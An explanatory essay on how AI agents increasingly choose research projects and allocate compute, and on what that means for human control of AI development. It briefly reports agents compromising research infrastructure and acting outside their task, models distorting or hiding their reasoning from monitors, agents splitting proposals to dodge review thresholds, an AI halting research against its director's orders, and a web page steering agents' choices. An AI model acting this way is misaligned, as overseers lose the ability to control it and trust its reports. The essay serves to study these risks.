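She could also set budgets for research areas instead of judging each project. She might give 400 GPU-days to factual errors, 300 to speed and 300 to misuse, and let agents choose the projects within each area. This takes three decisions a week. She would still choose the research areas, but agents would choose most of the questions. For example, they could use the budget for factual errors to study abstention, or to teach the model to sound less certain without being right any more often.

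She could also let all 50 projects start and examine ten at random. If five of the 50 are bad, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one, but if only one is bad, the chance falls to 20%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that agents often choose badly, but it is poor at preventing a rare disaster.

Approval thresholds direct a human reviewer's attention to expensive projects. If a laboratory runs five projects of 100 GPU-days and 50 of 10 GPU-days, a reviewer who examines only the five large ones sees half of the compute. AI agents could get around the threshold by splitting a large project into small ones, even without meaning to deceive the reviewer, if they had learned that small proposals are approved faster. A small project can also matter more than a large one, because a test that takes an afternoon may determine what the laboratory does for the rest of the year.

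Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation," in which the subordinate starts work without asking and the superior can stop it later at some loss. She does so only when the savings would exceed the loss. This keeps the chips busy and lets her judge early results instead of promises, but she still has time for only ten projects, so she needs a way to choose which ones to review.

An AI reviewer could do that, or could shorten the list before she reads it. If agents submit 200 proposals and the reviewer passes ten to her, she makes the final choice, but only after the reviewer has rejected 190. The reviewer would have a lot of authority in practice, even though it could not approve anything.

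The best arrangement probably combines several of these. She might set three budgets, approve the two or three largest projects herself, and spend the rest of her time reviewing a random sample of the others. She would then know fairly well what the laboratory was doing, but agents would still choose most of its questions.

### A funding agency for ten thousand agents

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents make nearly all the decisions about how resources are spent. Its Research City has about 10,000 AI researchers. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who propose projects and direct groups of other agents. The principal investigators belong to laboratories that share one pool of compute. A human "mayor" sends chosen laboratories a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a deadline. Each principal investigator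 either submits a proposal or writes an argument against doing the work.

Three AI judges score every proposal. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the possible result justifies the risk of failure. The highest-ranked proposals receive compute until the budget for that call for proposals runs out. In the first rounds, the laboratories submitted about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. No person was involved between the opening of each call and the first results.

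The mayor began with a single instruction to improve the first stage of training language models. The laboratories read the literature and settled on "growth", in which developers build a large model from a smaller, already trained one. An early paper found a small gain but left open whether the compute used to train the small model should count. A laboratory not involved in that work won compute to rebuild the experiment with the small model's training included. It reported that growth could reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. Several laboratories have tested whether growth is still better when the small model's training is counted, and they don't all agree.

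The mayor, a human, held formal authority throughout and decided to keep paying for the work, but the agents had much of the effective authority because they largely determined what the work was about. Asaria and colleagues say that the mayor wrote each later call in response to the laboratories' papers and drew its details from them.

The system receives too many proposals, with nearly a hundred for one small call. Human scientists write fewer because each one takes them weeks, but agents can write another with little effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number from each laboratory, or filtering them before full review. They also expect that once reputation affects funding, laboratories with early successes will keep winning whether or not they deserve it. To counter this, they suggest a lottery among proposals close to the cut-off.

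Research City shows that AI agents can allocate compute without people deciding each step, but not yet that they allocate it well. Asaria and colleagues have not compared Research City with a simpler arrangement given the same compute, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers. The judge that looks for bold bets also gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other judges did. Either the agents propose few bold ideas or that judge is too harsh and needs adjusting.

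### Why competitors tend to delegate

A director with no rivals might leave 80% of her chips idle until she could review more proposals. If she had rivals, the idle chips would put her at a disadvantage. Suppose a reviewed project is worth 1 on average. A cautious laboratory that runs only its ten reviewed projects gets 10. A rival that also runs 40 unreviewed projects gets 30 if those are worth 0.5 each, and 14 if they are worth only 0.1 each. The rival does worse only if its unreviewed projects do more harm than good on average, and it may not notice harm that falls on somebody else.

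Urgency also makes careful review less attractive. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will soon be obsolete, so each week of investigation leaves it less time to earn money. The shorter that time is, the sooner the superior should stop investigating and accept the recommendation. AI companies that release a new model every few weeks are in much the same position.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expects some institutions to combine people and agents, and others to become agent-only where agents "outcompete on speed or cost". Companies do sometimes accept delays. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and the compute it used for such training fell sharply. But a company is more likely to pause after an incident than to leave most of its chips idle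 every week because a director can review only so many proposals. A rule that bound every competitor would remove the disadvantage of careful review, but someone would have to enforce it.

### What OpenAI's agents do and what they decide

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher, planned for March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

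By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, they had done less than one. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how much further their use had grown:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
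| Daily spending at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The spending figures use OpenAI's customer prices, so the company's own costs may be lower. The agents' success rates are estimates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents. The rates also varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

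None of these figures measures who directs the research. The September report comes closer by sorting the agents' output with Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which includes deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

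The small share of planning in the text is weaker evidence than it seems, because decisions take few words. An agent might write 5,000 lines of code to prepare an experiment and one sentence recommending that the team cancel it. That sentence would be a tiny fraction of the text, even if cancelling the experiment freed a thousand GPUs.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is clear evidence about who holds formal authority. Assessing effective authority would also require knowing how often those people reject the agents' recommendations. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting these rejections and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A low count could mean that the agents recommend what people want or that people have stopped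 checking.

Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from suggest that people still had most, but not quite all, of the influence. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A researcher who thought people still had better ideas had no confidence that this would last long.

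OpenAI also asked the researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, and the answers concern the value of the agents' work rather than the agents' judgement. But a team willing to give up that much compute to keep its agents has a strong reason to keep them busy.

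Every researcher who launches agents also allocates compute. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used almost ten times as much compute as the median researcher. Unless somebody sets limits, much of the compute that agents use will go to the researchers most comfortable running many agents, whether or not their projects matter most to the company.

### When every agent picks the same project

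Allocation also affects how many different ideas a field tries. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows that a group of researchers can do badly even if each one chooses sensibly. He imagines chemists who can use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that one method is more promising, so they all use it. If that method fails, nobody has tried the other.

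Kitcher supposes that each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

*chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))*

The chance can never exceed *p*, however many people join, and *k* measures how much difference each extra person makes. For simplicity, he assumes that at most one method can work. With *N* people in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

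*n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and the limits are 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. The formula assigns 55 chemists to the better method and 45 to the other.

| How 100 chemists choose | On the better method | On the other | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 66 | 34 | 73% |
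| A coordinator picks the best split | 55 | 45 | 74% |

The prize-seekers spread out because a chemist who joins a crowded method has to compete for credit with everyone else using it. Kitcher concludes that ambition can make a scientific community more successful than pure devotion to the better method would. His historical example is continental drift, which faced apparently decisive objections in the 1920s and 1930s. He thinks it was good for geology that a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it anyway.

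In another version of the model, ambition fails because a method is nearly useless until enough people adopt it. No single chemist gains by switching, so everyone may keep using their current method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. This supports some central control over allocation, but an AI system that could reassign 30 agents would do just as well as a human director.

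Later work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon casts doubt on how general these results are. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, an outline of that work, Weisberg writes that slightly weakening two of the main assumptions in models like Kitcher's qualitatively changes how the models behave. He and Muldoon therefore doubt that competition for credit can ensure the best division of labour. In the example above, the prize-seekers have to know how many others use each method, but real scientists know this only roughly.

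AI agents that choose separately may not know it at all, and they resemble one another far more than chemists do. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports what happened when Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. The agents clustered as much as they would have if they had chosen from a pool of only about 60 equally popular projects. A weighted random draw raised that figure to about 890. (This can exceed the number of agents because it reflects how rarely their choices coincide. If agents spread evenly over 890 projects, two of them would pick the same one about once in 890 times.)

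To make the draw, an agent divides the field into five to ten options, lists some example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It then picks an option with a random number generator, because language models can't choose randomly by themselves, and repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. The random draw spread the agents out, while listing options and then picking a favourite did not clearly help.

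The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project it considers second-best, and Fantl's group could not measure how much value is lost as a result. The draw may still be worthwhile because it makes agents less likely to duplicate each other's work. Suppose two agents can each work on a project worth 10 or one worth 8, and that doing the same project twice adds nothing. If both choose their favourite, they produce 10. If each draws at random, with odds proportional to value, they produce about 13.6 on average. A coordinator who assigned one agent to each project would get 18.

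Choosing projects at random is most useful when nobody can see what all the agents are doing, such as when they work for different laboratories. Within one laboratory, a shared list of current projects would probably work better. Some duplication is still useful, because a second agent may find a mistake in the first one's result.

Fantl's group then tested whether agents would use the draw if they found advice to do so on a web page. The group ran about 5,300 agents on six Claude and GPT models, asked them to find a research direction, and placed a link to the page in their search results. The wording of the page's title mattered most. Among GPT-6 Astra agents, 4 of 20 drew their project at random when the title was an instruction to do so, compared with 15 of 16 when it was an offer of help in picking a good project when many agents are choosing at once. OpenAI's agents often objected to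 orders, saying that a web page had no authority over their task. None of the 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened the page.

The agents were right that the web page had no formal authority, but it still changed what many of them chose to study when its title gave advice rather than an order. A director who lets agents search the web for a research direction may therefore be sharing her effective authority with strangers who write persuasive titles.

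## What happens to human control if AI chooses the research

An agent that picks its topic because of a persuasive web page may waste a few days of computing. Much more is at stake when the research is about building better AI, because the results go into the systems that will choose the next projects. People who worry about catastrophic risk, meaning harm too great to undo, care who directs this work because AI could improve faster than people can check it, or in ways nobody asked for. It could also give a handful of people the output of an enormous organisation.

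These dangers can occur separately. Agents that choose every project will still make slow progress if they have few chips, and a human director who makes all the choices may still use the results to do something terrible.

### If people no longer set the pace

The essay from Anthropic's institute describes three possible futures for AI development.

| | Progress stalls | AI does most of the work | AI builds its own successors |
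|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs research | People | People set directions and judge results | AI systems, while people oversee and verify |
| What limits the pace | A missing idea, or too few chips or too little electricity | The steps that people still do slowly | Compute, and how efficiently AI learns to use it |
| Anthropic's view | Unlikely | Likeliest | Plausible, and the hardest to predict |

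Every ability Anthropic can measure has kept improving, so it doubts that progress will stall. The length of software tasks that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. A stall would give governments the most time to adapt, but it would not remove the danger. In a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software, faster than people could repair them.

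In the future Anthropic considers most likely, people keep choosing the direction of AI research, so their decisions still limit its pace. If AI systems could build their own successors, that limit would disappear. Progress could then be very fast, but constitutions would still restrict how soon elections could be held. If five years' worth of progress took one year, a legislature would have a fifth as long to respond.

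Anthropic published this in June, and Pachocki (2026) goes somewhat further in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September. He writes that OpenAI's internal results lead him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He has seen evidence that outsiders have not, which is a reason to take him seriously and also makes his claim hard to check.

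### A taste-only singularity

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast how quickly AI might improve as it takes over AI research. In their model, AI first automates a company's coding. It then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. After that it improves itself, and in some simulations it reaches superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

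Once AI does all the coding, better coding makes little difference, because experiments have to wait for chips. Better research taste still helps, since a researcher with more taste learns more from each experiment. But new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, the result is a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the one before, even without more chips.

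Suppose, for illustration, that one doubling takes ten months and improves the system's taste enough that each experiment produces 50% more progress, but the next doubling requires 20% more progress. The next doubling then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long, or eight months. If the same pattern continues, the one after that takes 6.4 months, and the first ten take about 45 months in total. Mathematically, any number of further doublings would fit into the following five months, although physical limits would prevent this.

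Swapping the two percentages makes each doubling take 1.25 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take almost 28 years. The outcome depends heavily on how fast taste improves, which forecasters had to guess until recently.

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess with the trend from *TasteVal*, their test of how efficiently AI chooses experiments. They compared each AI's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's own settings for the model imply a doubling about every 8 points.

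| | Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The 95% interval around their 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so their data are compatible with Kokotajlo's original figure. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the trend will continue and hold at the much larger scale of a leading laboratory, and that AI is getting better at choosing problems as fast as it is at choosing experiments. Recent models in Hall and Myers's study still lagged in their choice of questions, and if AI's skill at choosing problems improves more slowly, the new figures are too high.

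Kokotajlo and his colleagues are cautious about the model too. Only some of its settings are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts its forecast of when automation will arrive more than its forecast of how fast AI would improve afterward.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep accelerating algorithmic progress by itself. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A modest human role might therefore slow AI progress considerably, which also gives a company in a race a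 reason to eliminate that role.

### Clark's forecast and the remaining bottlenecks

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives AI a 30% chance of building its own successor by the end of 2027 and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. His estimate for 2027 is lower because he thinks the work needs some creative ideas of a kind that AI had not yet produced. If AI hasn't done this by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

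Clark usefully says what would change his mind. But the date could also pass because chips ran short or governments intervened, and neither would be evidence about AI's creativity. His scenario also keeps a small role for people. He told Axios that somebody would be able to tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do the rest. That person would set the goal but leave the system to decide what "better" meant.

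In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue that progress might remain slow even if AI acquired good research judgement. Laboratories could run short of compute, have to wait for data from the physical world, or meet obstacles that current ones hide. Few people saw how much energy infrastructure would matter, for example, until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If such obstacles remain, making the automated parts of research a hundred times faster would speed up research as a whole only slightly.

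Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues give a good reason to doubt precise dates for superintelligence, though they do not claim to know how many obstacles remain. Their argument is less reassuring about human control, because AI systems could choose all of a laboratory's research even if each result took months.

### Obeying every instruction and still drifting

Suppose the research director at the laboratory with the error-prone model tells an AI system to make the laboratory's models more trustworthy. The system reasonably starts with factual errors. That project produces a better test for errors, so the projects that follow use it. A year later, the models rarely get short questions wrong, but nobody has studied whether they flatter users or mislead them about long contracts. The system has followed its instructions, and the director might have approved each project if she had seen it by itself.

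Pachocki gives a reason to expect this kind of drift. Current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and his company, OpenAI, has to counter this by deliberately choosing what to work on. OpenAI believes it could improve its models at mathematics by concentrating on it, but has not made this a priority because Pachocki considers automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement more urgent. A system told only to make the models more capable could have chosen mathematics and still followed its instructions.

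Pachocki divides the problem of getting AI to do the right thing into goal alignment and value alignment. A system with goal alignment tries to achieve the goal people give it, which includes trying to understand what they meant. A system with value alignment holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is new. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term.

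A system told to halve the wrong answers on a certain test mostly needs goal alignment. If it is told to make models more trustworthy, it needs much more value alignment, because it has to decide what the director would care about if she had thought of it. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary between the two is blurry, and a system with very good goal alignment might ask the director what she wants. But she gave it a broad instruction because she did not have time to decide everything, so it can't ask her about every project.

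Values can also fail to carry over to new situations. Pachocki describes an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

Developers can train values by rewarding a model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks. According to Pachocki, this can work very well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covers. Few training exercises can resemble a year of choosing a laboratory's projects. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good conduct. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to suit the objective. A research system that did this could argue convincingly that safety required a project it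 already favoured.

A director might detect this by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

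### Flaws passed from model to model

If a flawed system builds its own successor, the successor may inherit the flaw. Clark illustrates the danger with an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation:

*accuracy after n generations = 0.999ⁿ*

Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. The formula holds only if every generation adds flaws and none repairs any. If each generation also repaired a tenth of the flaws it inherited, the flawed share would level off at about 1%. But if each generation increased the flaws it inherited by a tenth, a flawed share of 0.1% would grow to about 12% after 50 generations, even if no other flaws appeared.

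Whether flaws grow or shrink would depend partly on which research the AI systems chose. If they preferred projects with quick, measurable results, they might do little of the slow search for flaws. People might also find it hard to step in. Clark warns that as AI systems set more of the research agenda for their own training, the methods could change so much that people would lack the intuitions to understand them.

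Anthropic also describes a much better possible outcome, in which AI systems are so well aligned, and have such good research taste, that they solve alignment problems people had not. If they could not solve them, they might be wise enough to stop development. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future, and that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which outcome is coming.

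Anthropic's agents succeeded at reducing misbehaviour in AI models, which is encouraging, but people had chosen that problem. Their success doesn't show that the agents would have chosen safety research over research that made models more capable.

A system that stopped its research against the director's orders would be failing at goal alignment, possibly because its value alignment was excellent. The director might be unable to tell such a refusal from a malfunction or an attempt to use the chips for something else. She could also replace the system with a more obedient one, and its good judgement would then protect nobody. AI's own restraint would work as a safeguard only if people were willing to accept a refusal they did not fully understand.

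### A few people and a large computer

If the technical problems were solved and AI systems pursued exactly the goals people gave them, the danger would come from the people who set those goals. In September, Pachocki repeated his earlier warning about concentrated power, describing "a few people operating a large computer". According to The Decoder, he had predicted in the March interview that data centres could eventually take over the work of whole corporations such as OpenAI or Google.

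AI could still be misused even if people stay in charge of research. In the future Anthropic considers most likely, people still set the direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. Anthropic warns that somebody could use this capacity to watch an entire population or manipulate people with individually tailored messages.

Large projects used to need the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object. Suppose one person in a thousand would refuse to take part in an abuse of power and would expose it. A project that employs 10,000 randomly chosen people is almost certain to include at least one such person. With five people, the chance is about 0.5%, and probably lower in practice, because a leader who needs only five can choose loyal ones.

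AI systems with good values might check the power of a few people by refusing to help them. Goal alignment alone would not provide this protection. But a system that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse a legitimate research director, so the protection reduces human control in the ordinary sense. Someone also has to choose which values the system learns, and that person may be one of the few whose power the system is supposed to check.

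Deliberate misuse could also lead to a loss of control. Pachocki expects that an agent trained to do harm may behave more maliciously than its operator intended. A group that built such an agent to gain power might then be unable to control it.

### Which decisions to keep

People who can't make every research decision have to choose which ones to keep. A laboratory could, for example, keep control of the purpose of the research, its budget, when to stop, and what to release.

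| Decision that people keep | What it can limit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drift, if people keep comparing the research with it | Almost any project fits a vague purpose |
| Budget | Pace | AI with better taste gets more from the same chips |
| Stopping | Pace and drift | Nobody notices the problem in time, or competitors carry on |
| Release | Harm from public use of a model | The laboratory uses the model privately to build the next one |

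A laboratory could use a new model to choose research, train successors and gain power without ever releasing it. Release exposes the public to the model, but it is not necessarily the most important decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sensibly treats research, use by staff and public release as separate stages.

A budget is easy to enforce inside a laboratory, but in a taste-only singularity it would only delay the outcome. In the earlier illustration, halving the number of chips would at most double the time each doubling took, and each doubling would still take less time than the one before.

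The ability to stop the research is probably the most important form of human control, because people who have it can still correct a bad purpose or an excessive budget. Stopping research also takes less understanding than directing it. A director who doesn't know which of 50 projects is best can still halt all of them if she can't tell what they are for.

Human control depends greatly on whether research continues or stops by default. If it continues until somebody objects, a director with too little time will let most of it continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, a run would wait if nobody had time to examine the evidence. The rule would achieve less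 if AI wrote the documents and the director signed them without reading them.

Stopping is also difficult when rivals continue. Anthropic points out that a company that pauses alone mainly changes who is in the lead. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The developers would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They would also have to detect cheating, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

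Pachocki wants safety requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies can enforce. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. Outside enforcement would help with competition and take some power away from the few people running a laboratory, who could control all four decisions in the table and use them for their own benefit.

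Outsiders with the right to stop research might not use it in time. Axios reports that the Anthropic Institute's research agenda includes studying how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI suddenly and very rapidly improves itself. The exercise would test the decisions of laboratory leaders, boards and governments. It could reveal, for instance, that a board needs three days to meet about a system that starts a new set of experiments every hour.
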